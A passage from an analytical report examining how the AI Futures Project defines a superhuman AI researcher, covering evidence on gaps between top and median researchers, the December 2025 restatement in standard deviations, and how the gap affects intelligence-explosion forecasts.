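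Other studies have found even greater inequality. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about 11 had three. By this rule, around 60% of authors publish only once, so the median author has one paper, while the most prolific should have about 60 in a group of 100 authors and about 600 in a group of 1,000. If the value of AI researchers followed Lotka's law, the gap between top and median would depend mostly on how many researchers the company employed, so it would be useless as a unit.

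O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied this kind of inequality on a much larger scale. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they took the five leading journals in each of 54 fields and counted the articles that 490,185 authors had published there between January 2000 and June 2009. They then fitted a bell curve and a power law, which has a much heavier tail, to each field's counts. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields. On their measure of misfit, the power law averaged about 24,000 and the bell curve more than 44 trillion.

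The result is strong evidence against an ordinary bell curve, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only the ordinary bell curve with the power law. A lognormal curve also has a long right tail and might have fitted as well as the power law or better. O'Boyle and Aguinis's sample also left out anyone who had published nothing in those journals. The remaining authors averaged fewer than two articles each over nine and a half years, so the curve necessarily starts with a large number of people at one article and falls from there.

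Critics objected to how the study measured performance. mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015) begins with a thought experiment about driven, talented people who have all invested heavily in competing for the same thing. If a researcher counts only the prizes, performance will look extremely unequal even when the contestants are almost equally good. Space in the top five journals is such a prize. Beck, Beatty and Sackett similarly argued in 2014 that much of the study's departure from a bell curve came from its way of measuring performance. The heavy tails may therefore be real for output but exaggerate differences in skill.

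Aguinis later revised the claim about power laws. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven kinds of curve fit 229 samples with about 625,000 people, including writers, athletes, bank tellers and call-centre staff. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a curve with an exponential tail, which falls off faster than a power law. They treat the lognormal as a separate type, so it was the best fit in at most a quarter of the samples.

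They also link each curve to a process that could produce it. A lognormal arises when past success increases future output, so that people who are ahead extend their lead by a growing amount. An exponential tail arises when some people add to their output at a faster steady rate than others. Either process could occur in an AI company. A researcher whose first experiment succeeds may get more compute for the next one, and then produce more without becoming more skilled. Output would then be lognormal, but we couldn't infer anything about the researcher's skill from it.

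The size of the gap depends on which of these curves applies, though less than one might expect. In an exponential distribution, the best of 100 people produces on average about 7.5 times as much as the median person, and the best of 1,000 about 11 times as much. A pure power law can be far more unequal. In an example from Joo and colleagues with 1,000 people, the top tenth produce 99.5% of the total output, and the best person produces more than seven times as much as the runner-up. Nothing in the survey suggests that AI researchers are that unequal.

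All of these studies count what people produced over years, which also depends on luck, funding and who got credit. The SIAR definition is about how good people are at their tasks, so a top-to-median ratio of about 7 in output is best read as a loose upper limit for skill. The gap in skill could still be larger, because a count of papers treats a minor paper and a great one alike, and the best scientists may be ahead because of a few great papers.

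### Programmers

Experiments on programmers come closer to measuring skill, because everyone gets the same task. In the most famous result, from 1968, Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported that the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. Much talk about "10x programmers" comes from this number. But the result is one of the least reliable, because it compares the two extremes and mixes people who worked at an interactive terminal with people who had to submit their programs and wait for the results.

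DeMarco and Lister ran a better test in the mid-1980s, which they describe in *Peopleware* (1987). More than 600 developers from 92 companies wrote and tested the same program at their own workplaces. The best did about ten times as well as the worst and about 2.5 times as well as the median. The second figure is a direct top-to-median ratio on a common task, and it is close to the factor of 1.9 left over for engineering in the survey of AI researchers. Companies entered their programmers in pairs, and the two members of a pair differed by only 21% on average. Either good programmers tended to work together, or some offices made it easier to work well. The gap within one company, which the SIAR definition uses, is therefore probably smaller than the gap across the industry.

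A programming exercise leaves out the choice of what to build, where taste matters most, so 2.5 is more likely too low than too high for research as a whole. A reasonable range for the top-to-median gap at an AI company is from 2.5 to the factor of 7 found in Shockley's laboratories, and both of the survey's medians fall inside it. On the log reading, this range makes the SIAR equivalent to between 6 and 49 top researchers.

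## The restatement in standard deviations

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project restated the SIAR threshold as a rank among human researchers, so that it no longer depends on how much better the best researcher is than the median one. A forecaster estimates how rare a human researcher as good as the AI would be, then converts that rarity into a number of standard deviations. The top-to-median gap, which the group then put at 3.7 for taste, still affects how much a SIAR would improve research.

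### From ability to rank to SDs

The procedure is in a footnote, and it works for a person as well as for an AI:

1. Imagine drawing researchers endlessly from the process that produced the company's staff, for example by sampling from "parallel Earths".
2. Find the percentile of the AI among all these researchers.
3. Convert the percentile into SDs above the median with the inverse of the normal (bell) curve.

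The restatement uses parallel Earths because a real company has a limited number of researchers. An AI that beats all 1,000 researchers at a company is at the 100th percentile of that staff, and so is an AI that is a hundred times better. A bell curve reaches 100% only at infinity, so both AIs would have an infinite score in standard deviations. With an endless supply of researchers, there is always somebody better, so the two AIs get different percentiles just below 100.

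The third step turns the 50th percentile into 0 SDs, for example, and the 99.9th into 3.1. Writing s for the resulting score, the group's condition for a SIAR is

s(SIAR) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human)).

The median researcher scores zero by construction, so the condition reduces to s(SIAR) = 3 × s(top human). This formula is clearer than the one-line summary in the same post, where the gap between the SIAR and the top human is "2x greater than" the gap between the top human and the median, which some readers would take to mean three times as large.

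Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and its best is one in 1,000, which is 3.1 SDs above the median. The SIAR is then 9.3 SDs above the median, and only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would be that good. With 1,000 researchers per Earth, it would take about 10¹⁷ parallel Earths to expect one such researcher. (The figures in this section are this report's own calculations from the group's published parameters.) The procedure doesn't establish whether such a score corresponds to any real level of ability.

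A forecaster still needs the gap between top and median researchers to say what the AI could do. On the group's lognormal curve, taste multiplies by 3.7 every 3.1 SDs. The SIAR is three times that distance above the median, or 9.3 SDs, so it has 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste and 3.7², or about 14, times the top researcher's. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate of the gap from 3.7 to 4, which was already Kokotajlo's figure, and Halstead chose 4.35. With the SIAR still at 9.3 SDs, a gap of 4 gives it 64 times the median researcher's taste, and a gap of 4.35 gives it about 82 times.

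The footnote refers only to an AI's "capability level" and doesn't name a skill. The skill is probably taste, because the December SAR has to match the top researcher's taste, and the group has a separate requirement for coding: a SAR or SIAR must also be able to replace the company's coders within a compute budget. If so, the restatement also makes clear that the gap to double is the gap in taste, which the April definition left unclear.

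### Ranks and measured quantities

An SD is normally a measured quantity. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, argued about this in a comment thread on the scenario. One gave the example of runners with an average speed of 5 metres per second and an SD of 1 metre per second. Someone 9 SDs faster than average would run at 14 metres per second, and each further SD would add 1 metre per second. This reader suspected another of deriving SDs from people's ranks, so that the numbers always matched a perfect bell curve, and objected that nobody calculates SDs that way.

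The December definition does calculate them that way. Applied to running, it would start from the share of people slower than a given runner, so someone faster than all but one in 10²⁰ people would score 9.3 regardless of their actual speed. A second reader replied that one could define a "Speed Quotient" with an average of 100 and 15 points per SD, on which Usain Bolt would score about 195 and a car perhaps 10,000. That scale is sensible, and using it doesn't require imagining a human as fast as a car. But it relies on metres per second, a unit that applies to both cars and people, and AI research has no such unit.

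Ranking researchers requires only a judgement about which of two is better. The same AI also qualifies whether researchers are ranked by the value of their labour, by how fast research would go if everyone were like them, or by any other measure that puts them in the same order. April's log version guarantees this only if one measure is a fixed power of the other. The group doesn't explain why it switched to ranks for the SIAR, but this would be a good reason, especially since it wanted to use the same method for ASI, which covers jobs with no common unit of output.

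The advantage disappears above the best human, where there is nobody left to rank. No one can test whether an AI is better than a researcher who exists on one Earth in 10¹⁷. A forecaster has to estimate the AI's taste in some unit and then assume a curve that converts taste into rank. With the group's lognormal curve, the score is the natural logarithm of the AI's taste, measured as a multiple of the median researcher's, divided by 0.42. An AI with 51 times the median's taste scores 9.3, and the calculation doesn't involve parallel Earths.

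### How the threshold depends on headcount

The SIAR's score is three times the top researcher's, so any change in the top researcher's score moves the threshold three times as far. A larger staff usually has a better top researcher. The table covers companies of three sizes, on the assumption that they all hire from the same pool to the same standard, so that one SD is the same amount of taste at each.

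| Researchers at the company | Best researcher, in SDs | SIAR, in SDs | Rarity of a human as good as the SIAR | SIAR's taste, in median researchers | SIAR's taste, in top researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 7 × 10¹¹ | 19 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 51 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ | 113 | 23 |

A SIAR at the largest company has almost six times the taste of a SIAR at the smallest, although the median researcher is equally good at both. Even modest changes in company size matter. If two similar companies with 1,000 researchers each merged, the best of the combined 2,000 would typically be 3.3 SDs above the median, and the taste required of a SIAR would rise from that of 51 median researchers to that of 65.

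A forecaster could avoid this by using 3.7 as the top-to-median gap for a company of any size, which always gives 51. But one SD would then have to multiply taste by 1.76 at the company of 100 and by 1.42 at the company of 10,000, and there is no obvious reason to expect taste to vary so much more at the smaller company. The group uses 3.7 for the 99.9th percentile, so the number fits a company of about 1,000.

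The SIAR threshold also depends on luck, because the best of 1,000 researchers is usually noticeably better or worse than the 99.9th percentile. In 80% of companies that size, the best researcher would be between 2.8 and 3.7 SDs above the median. That puts the SIAR between 8.5 and 11.1 SDs above the median, with 37 to 111 times the median researcher's taste. A company that happens to employ one extraordinary person therefore needs an AI up to three times as good to reach the same milestone as a rival of the same size and quality. Forecasters can avoid this by using a typical best researcher instead of the actual one. The group's model does this with its fixed 99.9th percentile, though the footnote refers simply to the top human.

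### Where the two definitions disagree

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap in the logarithm of ability, while the December version measures it in standard deviations derived from rank. Doubling the gap means the same thing on both measures if the logarithm of ability increases linearly with the rank-based score, as it does when ability is lognormally distributed. With any other distribution, the two definitions will generally apply to different AIs.

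How different depends on the curve's upper tail. Suppose four forecasters agree that the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median's taste, but each assumes a different curve. All four put the SIAR at one in 10²⁰. They disagree about how good that person would be:

| Assumed distribution of taste | Taste at one in 10²⁰, in median researchers | In top researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bell curve | 9.1 | 2.5 |
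| Exponential tail | 21 | 5.6 |
| Lognormal | 51 | 14 |
| Power-law tail | 14,000 | 3,800 |

The log version of the April definition gives 51 median researchers in all four rows because it depends only on the 3.7, not on the rest of the curve. The linear reading of that definition would give the 9.1 in the first row. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the linear reading, but the new wording gives the same result if taste follows a normal distribution.

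The power-law figure is so large because each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.6 if the curve passes through 3.7 at one in 1,000. Going from there to one in 10²⁰ takes another 17 tenfold steps, which together multiply taste by thousands. On the lognormal curve, each step multiplies taste by less than the one before. The step from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies it by 1.4, but the last step before one in 10²⁰ multiplies it by only 1.1. With an exponential tail, each step adds a fixed amount, about one median researcher's worth.

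The best researcher, one gap above the median, is one in 1,000. A researcher two gaps above the median would be one in 3 billion, and a researcher three gaps above would be one in 10²⁰. Each gap multiplies taste by 3.7 on the lognormal curve, but on the power-law curve the first gap multiplies it by 3.7, the second by about 23 and the third by about 165.

April's log version counts an AI with 51 times the median researcher's taste as a SIAR. If human taste has the power-law tail, about one researcher in 250 million is as good as this AI. The AI is then 5.8 SDs above the median but only 2.7 above the best researcher. The December version requires it to be two gaps above the best researcher, and 2.7 SDs is less than one gap.

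Studies of other professions don't establish which curve is right for AI researchers, and the power law here is probably too extreme. But even without a power law, the definitions can give different results because companies choose whom to hire. Suppose that taste is lognormal across the field of 100,000 AI researchers, and that the company in the earlier example hires the best 1,000. Its best researcher is then 1.7 SDs above its median one on the field's curve. April's version puts the SIAR twice that distance above the best researcher, which makes it worth 14 top researchers if the best researcher is worth 3.7 median ones.

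The December procedure samples from the process that produced the company's staff, including hiring. One in 10²⁰ of the company's researchers is one in 10²² of the whole field, or about 9.75 SDs above the field's median. The company's best researcher is 4.3 SDs above that median. The gap between the best researcher and the SIAR is therefore about 3.2 times the gap between the company's median researcher and its best, instead of twice, and the SIAR has to be worth 70 top researchers instead of 14.

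The discrepancy arises because the procedure treats the staff as a complete bell curve, although they come only from the tail of the field's curve, and so misjudges how much taste each SD represents. Real hiring selects from the tail much less precisely, so the true discrepancy is probably smaller. The group's model can't show the discrepancy because it assumes that taste within the company is itself lognormal.

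### A fixed population for superintelligence

The dependence on who is in the comparison group is worse for ASI, which has to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median in nearly every job. In April the baseline was the median professional across each whole field, and fields differ greatly in size. The best of 200 translators of a rare language would typically be 2.6 SDs above the median translator, while the best of 2 million accountants would be 4.9 SDs above the median accountant. By the procedure above, an ASI would have to be 7.7 SDs above the median in translation and 14.7 in accounting, mostly because there are more accountants.

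Fields also differ in how selective they are. In a profession that rejects nearly everyone, the median member is already very good and the best may be only slightly better. The double gap is then small, so an AI could pass it with a modest lead over the best human. In a field that almost anyone can enter, an AI would need a much larger lead to meet the same rule.

The AI Futures Project based the median on everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and imagined them all professionally trained for the job. It wanted a fixed population because the requirement for ASI could otherwise vary a lot with a profession's size and competence. An ASI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States at this level, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

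The change raises the requirement most for selective professions. For example, a profession might consist of the best 1,000 of 100,000 possible trainees. Compared with the profession's own members, the ASI would be 9.75 SDs above the median, as calculated above for the AI company. If all 100,000 were trained and used as the comparison group, the best professional would be 4.3 SDs above the median and the ASI 12.8. In an unselective job, the median worker is already close to the median trainee, so the change barely affects the requirement.

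As worded, though, the change standardises only the lower end of the gap. The "best human" is still a real person, whose ability depends on how many talented people entered the field. If the 200 translators are ordinary members of the SAT-taking population, the best of them is still at about 2.6 SDs and the ASI at 7.7, as before. Taking the best human from the imaginary population too would give every job the same threshold, but there would then be no actual person to compare the AI with.

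When Lifland explained ASI on AXRP, he used a looser baseline, comparing the best human with the "median human". Taken literally, that baseline includes people who have never been trained for the job. Most people can't read a brain scan, so the gap between them and the best radiologist is largely due to medical training. Imagining that every SAT-taker has been trained removes this part of the gap and leaves the differences in ability that persist after training.

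For the SIAR, the group could have done the same by imagining that every SAT-taker had trained in AI research. The median would then stay fixed when a company's staff changed, so the threshold would move less. But the median member of that population would be far less capable than anyone a frontier company employs, and the insiders whose estimates the group relies on have never worked with such people.

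## How the gap enters the forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the top-to-median gap twice to estimate how soon a SIAR would follow a SAR. They used it first to work out how much more research the company would need, and then to work out how much faster its AIs would do that research. In the December 2025 model the size of the gap matters more, because it helps to determine whether AI research keeps speeding up after people have stopped doing it. (Calculations in this section that have no named source are this report's own, made from the published parameters.)

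### Nineteen years of research without AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time from SAR to SIAR by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research on AI algorithms improves the AIs' labour by the same factor. They measure cumulative research in years of human work at the 2025 rate. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the total will be about 10 research-years when an AI first matches the company's median researcher. People would then need another 5 years to build a SAR, which brings the total to 15. Crossing one top-to-median gap therefore multiplies the total by 1.5. The SIAR is two more gaps away, so the total has to be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, which takes it from 15 to 33.75. The difference is 18.75 years, which they round to 19.

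This calculation does not use the size of the gap. The best researcher could be worth two median colleagues or ten, and the answer would still be 19 years, as long as people needed 5 years to cross the gap the first time. The result depends on that 5-year estimate, which the two forecasters got by adding a little to their 4-year estimate for the step from SC to SAR, because an AI as good as the median researcher would probably arrive shortly before the SC. Their 80% interval for the 5-year estimate is 1 to 25 years.

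| Years from median researcher to SAR | Total research-years at SAR | Total research-years at SIAR | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 33.75 | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 25 | 35 | 429 | 394 |

The first and last rows nearly reproduce the published 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years, which comes from a random simulation. The interval is so wide because a slow first crossing raises both the total from which the step to the SIAR starts and the factor by which that total has to grow. Taking five times as long to reach the SAR therefore makes the next step 21 times as long.

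The starting total of 10 is a quick estimate that the forecasters held fixed for simplicity, but it matters less. The median answer would be 30 years with a total of 5 and 14 years with a total of 20.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked three professional forecasters from FutureSearch for their own estimates, which combined to a median of 11.5 years with a range of 1.75 to 27. That median isn't far from 19, but the forecasters evidently doubted the long tail.

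### From 25 to 250

The forecasters needed a progress multiplier for each milestone to convert human-only time into calendar time. They chose 25 for the SAR, a number that already includes the gap.

One method starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. They would have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain at 7, not 30. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. Finally they reduce it because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The result is 26. (The 7 contains a small slip. They assume that a company with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of its former speed. By their own formula a thirtieth of the compute then leaves 26% of the speed, where they have 22%, and the gain is nearly 8.)

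A second method starts from the interviews about 30 fast copies of every employee, where the typical answer was that AI progress would speed up fivefold. The forecasters double this because software accounts for only about half of current progress, multiply by 2.5 for quality as before, and arrive at a 24-fold speed-up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But both methods use the same 2.5, which is the square root of the survey's 6.25 gap in overall research ability. If the survey had found a gap of 4, both estimates would have dropped to about 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried a third method, which multiplied separate guesses about each way a SAR could help, but they set aside its result of 417 as too high.

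For the SIAR, they multiply by the taste gap of 3.25 twice more, which raises the multiplier from 25 to about 250. The human-only time, however, refers to the whole job. It starts from an AI that matches the median researcher overall, with strong coding making up for weak taste. So the 19 years cover two gaps in overall research ability, while the tenfold rise in the multiplier covers two gaps in taste. If the overall gap of 6.25 were also used for the multiplier, the SIAR's would be 25 × 6.25², or almost 1,000.

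### How 19 years become four months

The AIs would finish 19 years of human research in about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25, or four weeks at 250. The true figure lies between these because the AIs improve along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they interpolate exponentially, so equal steps multiply the speed by equal factors.

Suppose the multiplier rises in this way with the amount of research completed. It is then 79 at the halfway point, and the total time is

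(19 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.297 years.

The first factor is the time the work would take at a constant 25, and the rest of the expression, about 0.39, accounts for the time saved as the AIs improve. The result matches the published median of 0.3 years, or a little under four months. Interpolating by calendar time would give 0.19 years, so the forecasters' simulation probably interpolated by research completed.

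The same conversion turns the low end of the human-only interval, 2.3 years, into two weeks, which again matches the forecast. It turns the high end, 380 years, into about 6 years. The forecast gives 56 years, probably a misprint for 5.6, since elsewhere it gives 2034 as the late end of the 80% interval for the SIAR's arrival.

The FutureSearch forecasters expected this step to take a year, even though they thought it needed less research than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Dividing their estimate of 11.5 years of work by one year gives an average multiplier of around 12, compared with 64 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case. The two groups disagree mostly about how much AI researchers would speed up the work, and much less about how much research it takes to reach the SIAR.

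Changing the size of the gap has little effect on the April forecast. If the SAR's multiplier stays at 25 and the gap is 6.25 instead of 3.25, the step from SAR to SIAR takes about two and a half months. If the gap is only 2, it takes about five. Uncertainty about the human-only time, which is how long people would need to cross the gap, has a much larger effect, spreading the estimate from two weeks to six years.

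### The rate of return behind the forecast

Both calculations depend on r, a quantity in economists' models of AI progress. It is the number of times the value of AI labour doubles when the total amount of research doubles once. If r is above 1 and AIs do all the research, each doubling of that value takes less time than the last.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate r by dividing the size of the gap by the effort of crossing it. They estimate that crossing one gap multiplies progress by about 5, which is 2.3 doublings, and takes about 0.6 of a doubling in research. That makes r about 4. With the taste gap of 3.25, it would be 2.9. A wider gap crossed in the same time means a higher r, so their survey of eight friends directly affects whether they forecast an explosion.

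In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden get lower values by a different method. They start from how quickly software has improved as research inputs have grown, then adjust for compute bottlenecks and for AIs becoming smarter. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give acceleration about a 60% chance.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that efficiency trends miss most of the benefit of better algorithms. The trends measure how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015, but not how much compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025. That could be an enormous amount, or no amount might be enough. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to measure the missing benefit.

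If the two versions of r are comparable, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, an r of 1.2 means people would need 17 years, rather than 5, to cross a taste gap of 3.25 for the first time. The two gaps from SAR to SIAR would then take about 164 years of human research, or two and a half years for the AIs at the same multipliers.

### Taste and effective compute in the newer model

The December 2025 model no longer asks anyone to guess human-only time. It follows a loop instead, which Lifland explained on AXRP:

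1. Better taste gets more research out of the same experiments.
2. The research adds to an accumulated stock.
3. A larger stock makes AI software more efficient.
4. More efficient software gives the AIs more effective compute, and with it better taste.

Two numbers determine whether the loop speeds up. The first, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Making software ten times as efficient requires the stock of research to grow by a factor of 10^β. The second, m, measures how much the AIs' taste improves as software becomes more efficient. A tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies their taste by 10^m.

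In the AI Futures Project's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each tenfold improvement in software then needs 2.07 times as much accumulated research as the one before, but the AIs do that research only 1.77 times as fast, so each improvement takes longer than the last. If m were larger than β, each would take less time, and better taste could sustain the acceleration without new chips or better coding, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

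The group estimates β by simulating AI progress since the early or middle 2010s and finding the value that fits. It can't estimate m this way because AIs have had little research taste until recently. Instead, it looks at how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on other measures, and assumes that AI taste will rise by a fixed number of SDs with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The published median implies about 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase.

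That rate measures only how fast an AI climbs past human researchers in a ranking. The top-to-median gap is used to work out how much more the AI's experiments are worth after the climb. At 3.7 times the taste for every 3.1 SDs, a rise of 1.35 SDs multiplies taste by 1.77, the factor in the loop above.

By these figures, a SAR needs about 200 times the effective compute of an AI with median taste, and a SIAR needs about 38,000 times as much as a SAR. As in the April forecast, the distance doesn't depend on the gap between the best and median researchers, because the model measures distance in SDs. The gap determines how fast the AIs cover it.

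### When taste alone is enough

The two forecasts can be compared by how long each doubling of taste takes relative to the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling requires the research stock to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m), which is 2.41. The AIs are twice as fast as they were during the previous doubling, so they need 2.41/2, or about 1.2, times as long. The AI Futures Project gives the same figure, a 20% increase per doubling. With the April forecast's median parameters, each doubling took only about two thirds as long as the one before.

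For example, suppose the first doubling after the SAR takes three months and a SIAR needs 14 times the SAR's taste. The company would have its SIAR in seven months at the April rate and in fifteen months at the December rate.

The simulations vary widely around the median. The doublings get faster in 38% of the group's simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April forecast. A sharp speedup is more likely if automation comes early. Among simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the April medians. A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence quickly, because the full model also includes growing compute and some further help from better coding.

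The group attributes most of the difference between its two forecasts to how fast AI taste improves. The gap was already an explicit estimate in April and has hardly changed since, and the new value of β if anything favours fast progress.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a mathematical singularity would also require the loop to get shorter without limit. Growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to go round the loop once, which the paper calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. At the April rate, with a first doubling of three months, the tenth doubling would have to take about two days, and a company would have to design, train and test a better AI in that time. This objection is weaker for the SIAR, which arrives during the fourth doubling, when the company still has almost a month.

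Ord also points out that the usual equations make singularities look more likely than they are. Most models assume that the speed of progress is a fixed power of the AI's ability, so any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Other equations allow growth that outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. The AI Futures Project's model has the usual form because each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of SDs and each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. If each SD added a fixed amount of taste instead, taste alone could not sustain an acceleration, however wide the gap between human researchers.

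### How wide the gap would have to be

A wider gap raises m because the gap sets the value of each SD. The table varies the top-to-median ratio in taste and holds the rest of the December median case fixed, including β and the 1.35 SDs.

| Top researcher's taste, in medians | Taste gained per SD | m (compared with β = 0.315) | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | ×1.35 | 0.174 | 1.76 |
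| 3.25 | ×1.46 | 0.223 | 1.33 |
| 3.7 | ×1.53 | 0.248 | 1.21 |
| 4.35 | ×1.61 | 0.279 | 1.09 |
| 5.3 | ×1.71 | 0.316 | 1.00 |
| 7 | ×1.88 | 0.369 | 0.90 |

The median case changes from slowing down to speeding up at a ratio of about 5.3. The evidence on researchers and programmers supports a range of 2.5 to 7, so it can't show whether the real gap is above or below 5.3. The upper part of that range is less plausible for taste alone, though, because it comes from measures of whole careers. The forecasters' own estimates of the taste gap, from 3.25 to 4.35, are all below 5.3. If the gap is about 2.7, as it is after the earlier allowance for luck, each doubling would take 60% longer than the last.

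The forecast's outcome also depends on how fast AI taste improves. With Halstead's August estimate of 4.35, AI taste would need to rise only 13% faster, at 1.52 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, to change the outcome, and nobody knows that rate to within 13%.

The model is just as sensitive to how rare the "top" researcher is, though this assumption attracts less attention. The group treats a researcher with 3.7 times the median taste as the best of 1,000. But someone asked about the best researcher at their company may think only of the hundred or so colleagues whose work they know. If 3.7 describes the best of 100, that person is 2.3 SDs above the median, and each SD corresponds to a larger increase in taste. In that case m is 0.33, and the median simulation accelerates even though the survey answer is the same. The simulation accelerates whenever the group is smaller than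 about 130 people.

Doubling the gap shortened one step in the April forecast by about a month, but in the December model a smaller change in the gap can determine whether the doublings speed up or slow down.

### Measuring taste directly

On AXRP, Lifland said that the speed at which AIs gain taste as they become more capable was the most important number for a fast intelligence explosion, and that nobody had studied it publicly. P-Zero Research has since published a measurement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, each with 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote and ran the code in every run. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard of comparison.

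Their measure of taste is close to the one in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the expert needs 20 hours of compute to reach a score that an AI model reaches in 10, the AI model has twice the expert's taste. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this measure. Since December 2025, the best taste scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

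Jaffe and Sherburn then compared taste with general capability, measured by an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Taste doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, whereas Kokotajlo's August parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points. When they put their figure into the AI Futures Project's model, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

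This method works out how fast taste grows without using the top-to-median gap or any SDs. Kokotajlo estimates the gap at 4, and he would have to raise it to about 11 to get the same increase in m from the gap alone. No survey or study of human researchers has found a gap near that size for taste.

The measurement is still too uncertain to settle the matter. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. The tasks also leave out the choice of problem, which is a large part of taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn assume that this skill improves just as fast. Two of their findings give reason to doubt that. Among the 540 AI submissions they classified by originality, none contained a component new to the literature. When they compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring how much compute each model used, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months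 with no recent acceleration. On the other hand, AI companies may not yet be training their models for taste, and could speed up its improvement if they did.

Even with a precise measurement of this kind, a forecaster would need to know the gap between the best and median researchers at a frontier company to say how far an AI is from being a SIAR, because the SIAR is defined by that gap. An AI with 2.3 times the taste of the best of a few experts may or may not be better than the company's best researcher.

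## Where the multiple of two comes from and what changing it does

A forecaster who knew the exact size of the top-to-median gap would still have to decide how many gaps to put between the best human researcher and a SIAR. In their April forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland stipulate two. They explain what doubling the gap means, but not why they chose two rather than one or three. In its December footnote, the AI Futures Project measures the gap much more carefully, then uses the same multiple without comment. On AXRP, Lifland gave the double gap as the precise version of "much better", and the conversation moved on without discussing why the multiple was two.

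Readers have mostly taken the multiple of two as given too. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one reader estimated that a company's median employee is about ten times worse at using compute than its best, so a SIAR would naively be 100 times better at it than the best employee. Lifland explained in the same comments how he had extended the scale to ASI, but neither he nor the reader gave a reason for choosing two.

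Although the forecasters didn't strictly need a reason for their choice, since a definition can't be false, it affects the date they forecast for the SIAR. They also use the same distance as a unit for estimating how far away ASI is.

### The Lindy-style argument

Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to justifying the multiple of two late in the April forecast, while answering a different question about why the progress multiplier wouldn't level off below 1,000. They appeal to Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. By this rule, a restaurant that has been open for fifty years will probably stay open for decades more.

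Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest, in a version of this rule they call "hand-wavy", that the fastest possible human researcher might be about as far above the top geniuses as the geniuses are above their more normal peers. If there were a thousand Earths, or a million, one of them would have a researcher with perhaps ten times the taste of today's best. They say this loosely matches the SIAR, which is also roughly ten times better than the best human.

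They describe the argument as highly speculative, and it doesn't specifically support two gaps. Taken literally, "about as far" means one gap. If the normal peers are colleagues at the same company, one gap is a factor of 3.25 in taste, which puts the ceiling well below ten.

The factor of ten does make sense if the normal peers are AI researchers worldwide. Going by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses, the best frontier researcher has 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide median. At the low end, one gap measured from the worldwide median is almost the same as two measured from the company median. At the high end, the same argument puts the ceiling at 33 times the best human's taste, or about three company gaps above it. (This calculation and the others below without a named source are this report's own.) The argument can therefore support one, two or three gaps, depending on who the peers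 are and how good they are.

Lindy's Law also gives only a very rough estimate. It works for durations because we usually come across a thing at a random point in its life. To apply it to ability, we would have to assume that the best human is equally likely to be anywhere between the median researcher and the ceiling. Even then, the ceiling has only a 50% chance of being between a third of a gap and three gaps above the best human. With the taste gap of 3.25, that range is 1.5 to 34 times the best researcher's taste.

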